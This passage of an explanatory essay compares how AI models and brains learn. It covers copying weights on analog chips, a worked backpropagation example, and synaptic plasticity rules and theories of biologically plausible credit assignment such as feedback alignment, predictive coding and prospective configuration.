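Hinton proposes giving up copying in return for cheap, low-power hardware. Digital chips need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy to make every copy behave alike. Neither would be necessary if each chip could learn to work with its own flaws. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off, and *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation. Hinton spent about his last two years at Google trying to run large language models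 on analog hardware using about 30 W, but never succeeded. At a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, he said that digital systems are probably a better form of intelligence but could not have evolved because they use too much energy.

Analog chips can run weights that were trained elsewhere, though the weights may need some further training on the new chip. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) tested a software-trained network on an analog chip after removing the chip's calibration, which let the strength of inputs from different synapses vary by up to a factor of four. Accuracy dropped sharply, but one more pass through the training data on the chip brought it back to 96.07%, compared with 96.31% on the calibrated chip.

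Learning on a chip can make weights easier to move. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) simulated the transfer of image-recognition networks to a second chip made of memristors, adjustable resistors that keep their setting. Networks trained in ordinary high-precision software lost a lot of accuracy. Without any retraining, those trained with the chip's help lost almost nothing in two cases and less than 2% in a third. This seems to be the opposite of what Hinton's argument predicts, probably because writing a value to a memristor causes a slightly different error each time. Training can't compensate for an error that keeps changing, so it favours weights that still work when they are slightly off. Fixed flaws, like the 1.2 in the example above, have the opposite effect. How hard a network is to copy therefore depends on which kind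 of error dominates in its hardware.

Analog values also drift after they are written. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI* describes a 2022 IBM algorithm that chooses which values to write, allowing for both writing errors and later drift. The algorithm nearly closed the accuracy gap with digital chips and kept it small for weeks, though IBM had not yet tried it on its newest physical chip.

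Language models are harder to copy, because a mistake in one token affects everything after it. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared these autoregressive models with diffusion language models, which start with a masked passage and fill it in over several rounds. In measurements that used a cluster of 16 analog flash chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much error in their weights. The advantage seems to come from committing to each token later, when more of the passage is in place.

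A compromise is to copy most of the knowledge and learn the rest on the device. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) keeps the pretrained weights of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights fixed on analog arrays and trains a small set of extra weights to adapt to the task and the hardware's errors. The method worked even when each device could hold only 20 distinct values, fewer than the roughly 26 strengths that Olin-Ammentorp estimates a synapse can have.

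Model size is still a serious limit for analog hardware. Earlier analog work used language models with 1 to 3 billion weights, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmable crossbar chips each hold fewer than 100 million weights. DeepSeek-V4 would need over 16,000 such chips.

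### Reading weights back out

To copy a network that has learned on an analog chip, an engineer must first read its weights, which is fairly easy for a single crossbar. The engineer applies a voltage to one input wire and keeps the others at zero. The current in each output wire then shows the weight at that crossing, including the effect of any fixed flaw. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 wires takes 1,000 such measurements. Repeating each one 100 times cuts random error tenfold, and if a measurement takes a microsecond, the full reading takes a tenth of a second. In the example above, the reading would be 0.6. If the engineer knew that the second chip's connection passes on 0.8 of the signal, they would write 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 there.

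This gets harder if the designers save energy by leaving out the circuits that give access to each array, or if signals pass through many non-linear stages before anyone can measure them. In *Hinton*, the LessWrong forum user the gears to ascension (2023) suggested scanning such a chip, using a trained converter to fit the scan to new hardware and then correcting the remaining errors by distillation. The copy would not be exact, but it could be better than one made by distillation alone. Nobody in the exchange tested this, but the recovery after one pass of retraining in the 2020 experiment makes it plausible. The owner would have to do it only once, because the digital version could then be copied anywhere.

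Kleiner points out that Hinton's account has two readings. Mortal computation could be ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't fully know, in which case better measurement would make copying possible. Or it could depend on physical properties that no digital program can reproduce, so measurement wouldn't be enough. The chip experiments fit the first reading well, but they don't show which reading is right for brains. A copy of a brain probably wouldn't have to be exact, though, since synapses release transmitter partly at random and constantly change strength.

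Even a complete measurement of one person's brain couldn't be copied into another's, because the second brain lacks matching connections and already holds that person's own memories. Two chips of the same design have the same connections in the same places, so each value from one can be written to the same place on the other. A measured brain would need a simulation or a purpose-built device to run on.

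### One training run for many users

Copying a trained model lets developers spread the energy used in training over everyone who uses the model. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, which comes to 1.3 kWh each for a million users, about what a human body uses in 13 hours. Wright and colleagues put the number of people using AI products at over a billion. A medical school, by contrast, has to teach anatomy again to every new class, and most of what a surgeon has learned by practice is lost when the surgeon dies.

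Some companies now build a copy of the model into the chip. Wright and colleagues describe the HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 wired in at the factory. It runs about ten times faster than a GPU on about a tenth of the power. Every HC1 contains the same knowledge, so the model is immortal in Hinton's sense, but an owner who wants a newer model has to buy another chip.

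Identical copies also make the same mistakes. If a model misreads a certain kind of contract, it will misread it for every customer, whereas a hundred lawyers would probably not all make the same error. The developer can correct all the copies at once by sending out new weights. But copies with frozen weights don't pool their experience the way copies in training do, so what one user explains to a chatbot reaches other copies only if the developer later trains on it.

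## How weights change in transformers and synapses change in brains

Before copies of a model can average their proposed weight changes, each copy must compute its own. This requires credit assignment, which means finding how much each connection contributed to an error or a success. Credit assignment is hard because an early connection affects the output only through everything after it. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault may lie in synapses that serve vision, association or speech, or in all of these, and learning has to change the right ones.

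Transformers use one algorithm, backpropagation, to learn all their weights. In brains, experimenters have found several different rules for how synapses change, and nobody yet knows how these rules work together to produce learning.

### Backpropagation with two weights

Take a chain with an input x, a hidden unit h and an output y:

h = w₁x  and  y = w₂h

With x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the hidden unit is at 0.5 and the output is 1. Suppose the target t is 0. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is half the squared error:

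L = ½(y − t)² = 0.5

One way to find a weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, is to change the weight slightly and run the network again. Raising w₁ by 0.01 raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.5202, so the gradient for w₁ is about 2. Raising w₂ by the same amount raises the loss to about 0.505, so its gradient is about 0.5. But this method needs a separate run for every weight, which for DeepSeek-V4 would mean 1.6 trillion runs per update.

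Backpropagation finds all the gradients in a single backward run. It relies on the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the effects along a path. At the output, the loss rises by y − t = 1 per unit of y, and y rises by h per unit of w₂, so

∂L/∂w₂ = (y − t) × h = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

To reach w₁, the error has to travel back across w₂. The output rises by w₂ per unit of h, and h rises by x per unit of w₁:

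∂L/∂w₁ = (y − t) × w₂ × x = 1 × 2 × 1 = 2

Training then subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from its weight. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ becomes 1.95 and w₁ becomes 0.3. The output falls to 0.3 × 1.95 = 0.585 and the loss falls to 0.17. A second step lowers the output to 0.36.

The update for w₁ depends on the size and sign of w₂. Any change in w₁ shifts the output by twice as much, so w₁ gets most of the correction. If w₂ and the target were both −2, the output would be −1, again too high by 1, but w₁ would have to rise instead of fall.

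### From two weights to a transformer

In a larger network, a hidden unit usually feeds several others. Its error is the sum of their errors, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and that sum is multiplied by the slope of the unit's activation function. If a unit feeds one output with an error of 1 through a weight of 2, and another with an error of −0.5 through a weight of 3, its error is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, assuming a slope of 1. The gradient of any weight is the activity of the sending unit times the error of the receiving unit.

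Suppose a language model gives "door" a probability of 0.6 and "lock" 0.2 after "The key opens the", and the actual next token is "door". The error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for the "door" score and +0.2 for the "lock" score. Backpropagation carries these errors back through every layer, including attention. In the earlier attention example, 68% of the new information at the final "the" came from "key", so 68% of the error at that step goes back to the value vector of "key". The error in one prediction can therefore change how the model processes words much earlier in the text.

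Errors can shrink or grow as they pass back through many layers. If each of 61 layers multiplied the error by 0.9, less than 0.2% of it would remain, while a factor of 1.1 would make it 335 times as large. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023), a survey of learning algorithms, says that designers introduced normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard range, largely to deal with credit-assignment problems like this one. Transformers also add each layer's output to its input, and an error passes back through this addition unchanged.

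The gradient for w₂ contains h, a value from the forward run, so the training program has to keep activations until the backward run reaches them. Storing just one vector of 7,168 numbers per layer in DeepSeek-V4 takes about 437,000 numbers per token. For a million tokens at two bytes per number, that is 870 GB, enough to fill eleven H100s, and a real layer produces many more activations than one vector. Programs often discard some activations and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes extra arithmetic.

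The backward run needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward run, because each weight is used in two calculations, one to pass the error back and one to find the weight's own gradient. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, counting multiplications and additions separately. For 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, this comes to 8.4 × 10²² operations, which matches Patel and Singh's figure for the smallest Llama 2.

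The gradient from one short text is an unreliable estimate of the gradient over all the training text, so developers average gradients over a batch, often of millions of tokens. An optimiser then turns the average into weight changes. The simplest optimiser subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient, as in the chain. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the gradient's typical size. On the first step in the chain, Adam would change both weights by 0.1, although their gradients differ fourfold, and the output would fall to 0.76. Adam also stores two extra numbers for every weight.

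Post-training also uses backpropagation. This includes reinforcement learning, where rewards determine which answers the gradients make more likely. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that effectively all leading models use gradient descent with backpropagation, despite many proposed replacements.

### Why neuroscientists doubted that neurons could do this

Francis Crick, who turned to neuroscience after his work on the structure of DNA, was an early critic. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) called most neural networks unrealistic in important respects. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* quotes his view that year that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". The main objections are that the algorithm needs four things that neurons don't obviously have.

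**Backpropagation needs a return path that matches the forward weights.** In the chain, the error has to double on its way back because w₂ is 2. A computer reads the 2 from memory. A chemical synapse carries signals in only one direction, so a brain would need a second connection of the same strength running the other way. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. Whittington and Bogacz report that two-way connections are more common in the cortex than expected by chance, but they are not always present, and their strengths would still have to match.

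**Backpropagation has separate forward and backward phases.** The weight w₁ can't change until the network has produced its output and the error has come back across w₂. Ororbia points out that the two phases involve different operations and need precise timing, whereas neurons work without an external clock. Feedback in the cortex also alters the activity of the neurons it reaches, while the returning error in backpropagation changes only the weights.

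A single neuron would have trouble signaling an error with a sign and an exact size, because its firing rate can't go below zero. It could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but at the brain's average of about 0.7 spikes per second there is little room to go lower. In a fifth of a second, a neuron firing at that rate would produce 0.14 spikes on average, and usually none, so it would be poor at distinguishing an error of −0.4 from one of +0.2. A large group of neurons could distinguish them better. Spikes also make the slope of a neuron's input-output function hard to define, because the output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else.

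**A record of past activity.** By the time an error reaches a synapse, the neurons on both sides may be responding to something else. The update still depends on their earlier activity, such as the 0.5 at the hidden unit, so that activity has to be stored. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) lists this need for storage among the biological difficulties. The problem is worse in tasks that unfold over time, because the standard algorithm needs the activity from every moment that the error travels back through.

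These objections apply to backpropagation as computers carry it out, and several theories propose circuits that could approximate it in other ways. Most of the rules that experimenters have found at synapses use much less information than backpropagation does.

### Strengthening and weakening by joint activity

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another. The usual formula is

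Δw = η × pre × post

where Δw is the change in strength, η is a step size, and pre and post are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. This is a local rule, since both activities are available at the synapse. On its own it is unstable, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the synapse further. Ororbia describes several remedies, such as letting weights decay or setting an upper limit.

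To measure such changes, experimenters typically stimulate the sending neuron in a slice of brain tissue and record the voltage response in the receiving one, before and after a period of paired activity. A lasting increase is called long-term potentiation (LTP) and a lasting decrease long-term depression (LTD). Calcium inside the receiving cell largely determines which of them occurs. At synapses between excitatory cells in the cortex, strong rises in calcium classically produce LTP and smaller, longer ones produce LTD, according to Chou and colleagues' *Postsynaptic spiking determines anti-Hebbian LTD in visual cortex basket cells* (2025). A simple formula that allows both directions is

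Δw = η × pre × (post − θ)

where θ is a threshold. If θ is 10 spikes per second, an active input grows stronger when the receiving neuron fires at 15 and weaker when it fires at 5. A silent input doesn't change.

Chou and colleagues tested the same pairing, making the sending and receiving cells fire together, on two kinds of connection. It strengthened synapses between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, but weakened synapses from pyramidal cells onto basket cells, which are inhibitory. *The diversity of the plasticitome* (2026) presents this result alongside others in which the learning rule depends on the type of cell.

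O'Reilly describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) that challenges the Hebbian formula more directly. They made pairs of pyramidal neurons fire at 25 or 50 spikes per second for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100. After ten repetitions, a rise from 25 to 50 had strengthened the synapse and a fall from 50 to 25 had weakened it. Steady firing had no net effect at either rate.

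The product pre × post averages 2,500 for steady firing at 50 and about 1,560 for both the rising and the falling pattern. A purely Hebbian synapse should therefore have strengthened most under steady firing at 50, and equally under the other two. The threshold formula doesn't explain the result either, because it also gives the rising and falling patterns the same total change. The result needs repeating in other preparations and in living animals, because it comes from isolated tissue and O'Reilly's own theory predicted it.

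### The timing of single spikes

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity makes the change depend on which neuron fires first. If Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus that of the sending neuron's, a common formula is

Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ) when Δt is positive
Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ) when Δt is negative

A₊ and A₋ set the largest increase and decrease in strength, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. With τ at 20 milliseconds and a maximum change of 1%, an input that arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron's spike becomes 0.6% stronger, and one that arrives 10 milliseconds after the spike becomes 0.6% weaker. At 40 milliseconds, the changes are only about 0.14%. The rule therefore strengthens inputs that may have helped to cause the spike and weakens those that arrived too late to do so.

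In their classic 1998 experiment, Bi and Poo repeated pairs of spikes once a second in rat hippocampal neurons grown in a dish. Synapses strengthened when the receiving neuron fired within about 20 milliseconds after the input and weakened when it fired within about 20 milliseconds before it.

When pairs of spikes are a second apart, it is clear which spike in each pair came first. At 50 spikes per second, however, spikes are only 20 milliseconds apart, so most inputs come shortly after one spike and shortly before the next. O'Reilly argues that the simple timing rule doesn't generally apply to realistic activity, and that denser firing produces a pattern closer to the threshold formula. Much of the other evidence on plasticity may also not apply to realistic activity. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* (2022) points out that most evidence for stable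 changes comes from brain slices under precisely repeated stimulation, while activity in a living brain varies a great deal.

### Changes that bridge several seconds

A delay of 20 milliseconds is far too short for many things an animal has to learn. A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers only 4 millimetres in 20 milliseconds. Experiments on the hippocampus have found a rule that works over much longer delays, called behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity.

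Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity occurs at synapses from CA3 to CA1, two parts of the hippocampus. Many of the neurons there are place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. Strong input to the far branches of a CA1 neuron can set off a plateau, a large and lasting rise in voltage and calcium. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023), a single plateau strengthens inputs from CA3 that were active within seconds before or after it. The two neurons don't have to fire together, and the process doesn't need repetition.

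In experiments published in 2015 and 2017, Bittner and colleagues injected current into a CA1 neuron while a mouse ran on a treadmill, producing plateaus at a chosen spot. On later laps, the neuron fired around that spot. The window for strengthening extends further before the plateau than after it, so the neuron tends to begin firing before the mouse reaches the spot.

An active synapse must keep some trace of its activity for the plateau to act on. A simple version of the rule is

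Δw = η × P × exp(−|Δt|/τ)

where P is the size of the plateau and Δt is the time between it and the input. If τ is 1 second, an input 2 seconds away still gets 14% of the maximum change, whereas a timing rule with a τ of 20 milliseconds would give it practically nothing. The formula leaves out the difference between inputs before and after the plateau, and it doesn't include weakening.

O'Reilly suggests that input from the entorhinal cortex, which helps to trigger the plateaus, serves as a training signal for the synapses from CA3. That would provide more guidance than joint activity alone, but it would not indicate how much each synapse contributed to a later mistake. There is also evidence that these changes in CA1 are generally short-lived. O'Reilly considers this consistent with fast learning, in which CA1 adapts to pick out useful signals from more slowly changing representations in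 the hippocampus.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Neither joint activity nor the order of spikes indicates whether an action turned out well. Dopamine can provide this information. The global error signal that it may carry, according to Etter, is a temporal-difference error, which in its simplest form is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward an animal receives at a given moment and V is the reward it expects from then on. Suppose a monkey unexpectedly gets juice worth 1. Nothing was expected before or after, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After a light has come before the juice many times, the light itself raises the expectation from 0 to 1, and δ is 1 when it appears. The juice then gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, δ is −1.

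Recordings by Wolfram Schultz and others show roughly this pattern in dopamine neurons. The neurons first respond to unexpected juice, then to the light instead once it predicts the juice, and they briefly stop firing when expected juice fails to arrive. This fits a prediction error much better than a signal for reward itself, though dopamine neurons differ from one another and also respond to other events.

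In a three-factor rule, the activity of the two neurons marks a synapse for change, and a broadcast signal such as dopamine determines whether and in which direction it changes:

Δw = η × D × e

D is the dopamine level relative to its baseline, and e is an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that joint activity leaves at the synapse. Yagishita and colleagues tested when dopamine has to arrive, using slices of mouse striatum, in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (2014). They activated single spines, the small bumps on dendrites that receive most excitatory synapses, and released dopamine before or after. The spines grew only if dopamine arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input. That window is long enough to connect an action with a reward that soon follows, but not with one that comes minutes later.

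### The same two weights under local rules

In the two-weight chain, the Hebbian rule with a step size of 0.1 increases each weight by 0.05. This raises the output from 1 to about 1.13, further from the target of 0. The formula has no term for the target, so the weights would change by the same amount if the target were 2, and the output would then move closer to it.

One remedy is to replace the output's activity in the formula with its error:

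Δw₂ = −η × (y − t) × h

Ororbia describes this as a supervised form of Hebbian learning, and it changes w₂ exactly as backpropagation does. But the hidden unit has no target, so w₁ stays at 0.5.

For the three-factor rule, suppose the outcome is worse than expected by 1, so D is −1, and each trace equals pre × post. Both weights then fall by 0.05, which lowers the output. This helps if the target is 0. If the target is 2, the loss is the same, so D is too, and the rule still lowers the output even though it is already too low.

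| Rule | Output after one step, target 0 | Output after one step, target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.585 | 1.435 |
| Hebbian | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| Output error, w₂ only | 0.975 | 1.025 |
| Three-factor, D = −1 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

A three-factor rule can find the right direction if the neurons vary at random. Suppose the hidden unit happens to reach 0.6 instead of its usual 0.5. The output becomes 1.2, and with a target of 0 the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.72, so D is −0.22. If the trace is now the input times the hidden unit's deviation from its usual level, then

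Δw₁ = 0.1 × (−0.22) × 1 × 0.1 = −0.0022

and w₁ falls, as it should. With a target of 2, the same deviation lowers the loss to 0.32, D is +0.18 and w₁ rises. The rule works without any copy of w₂, because the outcome already includes the effect of w₂.

The drawback is slow learning. Backpropagation changed w₁ by 0.2, about 90 times as much. A larger step size would make up for this in a chain with one hidden unit, but not in a large network. If a thousand neurons vary at once, D reflects their combined effect, so a neuron whose variation helped will often get a negative signal because others did harm. Its own effect stands out only over many trials. This is a large part of why, as Whittington and Bogacz report, learning from a global signal alone is slow and scales badly with network size.

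### Two rules in one neuron

Most of these rules came from experiments on brain slices, neurons in dishes or artificially triggered events. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) instead followed individual synapses in living mice as the mice learned to press a lever after a tone to get water. The mice became faster and more consistent over two weeks of practice.

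The researchers used a microscope to watch pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex. One fluorescent sensor lit up when glutamate reached a synapse, and another showed calcium activity in the receiving neuron. This let the researchers compare a synapse's input with the neuron's output and see whether the synapse later grew stronger. A related paper, *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* (2024), notes that this kind of glutamate sensor doesn't directly measure how strongly an input affects the receiving neuron's voltage.

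Pyramidal neurons have apical dendrites, which reach toward the surface of the brain, and basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body. In a study described by Dolan (2025) in *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*, synapses on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. Synapses on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with nearby synapses, and the strengthened ones formed clusters. Most of the strengthening happened early in training, and it was more common in neurons that later became more involved in the movement being learned.

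These were correlations, so the researchers also stopped some of the neurons from firing. Synapses on the basal dendrites then strengthened less, while those on the apical dendrites were unaffected. This makes it very likely that a neuron's own spikes contribute to learning at its basal synapses but aren't necessary at its apical ones.

Both groups of synapses belong to the same cell and so share the same output spikes, yet blocking those spikes affected only one group. A single rule based on the activity of the sending and receiving neurons can't explain this. In the comparison of pyramidal and basket cells, one could say that each type of cell has its own rule, but that wouldn't explain a difference within one cell. In a transformer, by contrast, the attention tables and the feed-forward tables do different jobs, but every weight in them changes according to its gradient.

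The two rules could still share a mechanism. Chou and colleagues note that spikes weaken as they travel back from the cell body into the dendrites. Distant synapses may therefore depend more on their neighbours to produce enough calcium, and one calcium-based process could look like two rules because conditions differ along the dendrite. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and Wright and Komiyama say in *Your brain doesn't learn the way we thought* (2025) that they don't know exactly why or how the rules differ. The study covered only one type of neuron in one region of the mouse brain.

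In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama says the finding fundamentally changes how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. The finding narrows down which synapses change, but neither rule has a term for whether a lever press earned water. Some other signal, perhaps dopamine, would have to favour the synapses that contributed to successful presses.

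## Whether the brain approximates backpropagation

Neurons have no obvious way to run textbook backpropagation, but an approximation may be enough. The "backpropagation and the brain" hypothesis holds that feedback connections in the cortex alter the activity of neurons, that each synapse responds to differences in activity it can detect locally, and that the resulting changes go in roughly the same direction as those backpropagation would make. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* sets out to implement this hypothesis in a realistic circuit.

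"Roughly" can be made exact. Let Δw be the list of changes at every synapse and g the gradient, the list of slopes that backpropagation computes. For small changes, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ g · Δw

so the loss falls whenever Δw is less than 90 degrees away from −g, the direction of steepest descent. At 45 degrees, a change of a given size reduces the loss 71% as much as the best change of that size. Trial and error with a single broadcast reward also stays below 90 degrees, but only just. If a million synapses vary at random, a typical trial gives an angle of about 89.95 degrees and less than 0.1% of the best possible improvement. The hypothesis therefore has to claim more than that learning works. It claims that neurons receive individual error signals, which bring the angle far below 90 degrees.

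### Individual teaching signals in mouse neurons

Individual error signals are hard to look for in an ordinary task because nobody knows what a particular neuron contributes to, say, playing the piano. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning each neuron's role themselves. In each of six mice, they chose two groups of four or five neurons in the cortex. The difference between the groups' activity rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle, so activity in one group helped and activity in the other hindered. As the mice learned, the helpful neurons stayed about as active as before, while the unhelpful ones became less active.

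The researchers compared activity in each neuron's distant dendrites with activity near its cell body. When the error was shrinking, the dendritic signal was relatively strong in helpful neurons and relatively weak in unhelpful ones. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. A single broadcast signal would have moved both groups the same way. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that quieten the distant dendrites, the difference between the groups disappeared and learning suffered.

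Mark Harnett, who led the work, told MIT that it is the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The evidence that the signals differ between neurons is strong, but it is less certain that they drive learning. Quietening the dendrites could have disrupted learning in other ways, and Francioni and colleagues accept that the signals may partly reflect moment-to-moment computation. The signals also tracked changes in the error, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Several quite different mechanisms could produce such signals.

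### Feedback alignment

In the two-weight chain, backpropagation multiplies the output error by w₂ to find the change in w₁. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced w₂ on the return path with a random number b that never changes:

Δw₁ = −η × (y − t) × b × x

If b is 1 and w₂ is 2, w₁ just learns at half the speed. Learning can also succeed when b has the wrong sign, which is more surprising. Suppose x is 1, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2, the target is −1, b is −1 and the step size is 0.1. At first w₁ rises when it should fall, and in three steps the output goes from 1 to 1.78, further from the target. But a larger w₁ makes the hidden unit more active, and w₂ changes in proportion to that activity, so w₂ falls faster. On the eighth step w₂ becomes negative, matching the sign of b, so w₁ is now moving in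 the right direction. After ten steps the output is −0.89.

Something similar happens in larger networks. The fixed return weights shape the early forward weights, which in turn push the later forward weights into rough agreement with the return weights. In a simple test, the angle between the random feedback signals and those of backpropagation started near 90 degrees and shrank, though never to zero, and the network learned as fast as with backpropagation. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. When Lillicrap and colleagues randomly removed half the connections in each direction, feedback alignment still had an error rate of only 2.4%.

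Feedback alignment shows that a brain wouldn't need exact copies of its forward weights, at least for tasks of this size. It does not explain how neurons would represent both positive and negative errors. In the simple models, feedback changes only the weights, not the neurons' activity.

Return weights could also learn to match the forward ones. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes a 2024 study in which they do this using noise. Random fluctuations in one neuron show up in the neurons it drives, more strongly where the connection is stronger, so a return synapse can estimate the forward strength from how closely the two neurons fluctuate together. This would also help neuromorphic chips. EBRAINS's *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks* points out that their synapses have no access to one another's strengths either.

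### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, separate error neurons represent the difference between a neuron's activity and what other neurons predict it should be. Applied to the chain, the total error, or energy, is

E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(t − w₂h)²

During learning, the outcome fixes the output at the target, and the hidden unit changes until the energy reaches its minimum. With the chain's original values (x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and a target of 0), h settles at 0.1 instead of 0.5. The hidden error is then 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the output error is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The hidden error is w₂ times the output error, which is how backpropagation passes errors back.

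Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. This gives −0.4 for w₁ and −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02 for w₂, while backpropagation gives −2 and −0.5. The ratio of the two changes is 20 to 1 in predictive coding and 4 to 1 in backpropagation, but the directions of the two methods' updates are only 11 degrees apart.

Predictive coding matches backpropagation under special conditions. One is the "fixed prediction assumption" described in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, in which learning uses the activity that the input produced before any feedback arrived. Keeping h at 0.5 makes the output error −1 and the hidden error −2, so the weight changes are exactly −2 and −0.5, as in backpropagation. Another is that the outcome moves the output only slightly towards the target. If the output moves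 from 1 to 0.99, h settles at 0.496, and the weight changes are tiny but their ratio is almost exactly 4 to 1, as in backpropagation.

The circuit proposed in that paper puts error neurons in the upper layers of the cortex and the neurons that represent things in a deeper layer. Its connections between areas follow measurements from the macaque visual cortex. Learning runs continuously, with no separate forward and backward phases, and error neurons don't need one-to-one partners. As evidence, the paper cites many studies in which upper-layer neurons respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli.

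### Prospective configuration

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) consider it unnatural to restrict the feedback in a predictive coding network so that it matches backpropagation. Without the restriction, activity across the network first settles into a pattern that fits the outcome, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time. They call this prospective configuration and argue that it works better than backpropagation in the conditions animals face.

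In one example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Suppose one hidden unit connects the sight of the river to both expectations, and all three weights are 1. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight to "sound". With a step size of 0.1, the expectation of sound falls from 1 to 0.81, but the expectation of salmon also falls, to 0.9, even though it was correct.

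In prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at 0.67, between the value predicted from the river and the value the two outcomes require. This would make the expectation of salmon too low, so the weight to "salmon" rises to compensate. After the update, the expectation of sound is 0.92 and that of salmon is 0.99. For every 0.1 drop in the expectation of sound, the expectation of salmon drops by 0.053 with backpropagation but only 0.016 with prospective configuration.

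In simulations, this advantage grew with network depth. A 15-layer network learned to classify images faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation. Song and colleagues also report that prospective configuration did better when a network had to update after every example, had few examples, or learned several tasks. They found that it reproduced patterns from human and animal experiments on movement, fear and reward that backpropagation did not.

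Language models, however, learn from large batches, and averaging over each batch removes much of the erratic behaviour that hurts backpropagation on single examples. In the University of Oxford's *New research shows that the way the brain learns is different* (2024), Rafal Bogacz acknowledges a big gap between these abstract models and the anatomy of the brain, and Yuhang Song says simulating them on existing computers is slow.

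Song and colleagues describe prospective configuration as a fundamentally different principle from backpropagation, but the two methods' weight changes in the bear example are only 23 degrees apart. That is a good approximation under the definition based on angles. The disagreement is partly over whether the remaining difference is an imperfection or the reason that brains learn so well.

### Errors as changes in activity

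O'Reilly doubts that the cortex has separate error neurons, because its layers and cell types are so densely interconnected that error signals would be hard to keep apart from everything else. In O'Reilly's temporal-derivative account, the same neurons represent first a prediction and then the outcome. The error is the difference between the two states, so no neuron has to signal a negative number:

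Δw = η × pre × (post during outcome − post during prediction)

The two states come from the pulvinar, part of a relay structure called the thalamus. Many weak inputs from higher areas of the cortex create the prediction. Every 100 to 200 milliseconds, a few very strong inputs from lower areas fire in a burst and replace the prediction with the outcome. The pulvinar sends both states back to the cortex, where two-way connections spread the change from one area to the next. A neuron deep in the network therefore becomes more or less active according to its connections with the neurons whose activity was predicted wrongly. This approximates the gradient only if the return connections roughly match the forward ones.

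A synapse could detect the change by comparing a fast average of recent activity with a slow one. If the averages have time constants of 30 and 100 milliseconds and a neuron goes from firing steadily at 25 spikes per second to 50, then after 100 milliseconds the fast average is about 49 and the slow one about 41, a difference of +8. A fall from 50 to 25 gives −8, and steady firing gives zero. These are the directions that Jang and colleagues found in brain slices. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes do the comparison, with CaMKII strengthening the synapse and DAPK1 weakening it. Both respond to the same calcium signal, but the theory requires CaMKII to respond faster.

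### Learning through time

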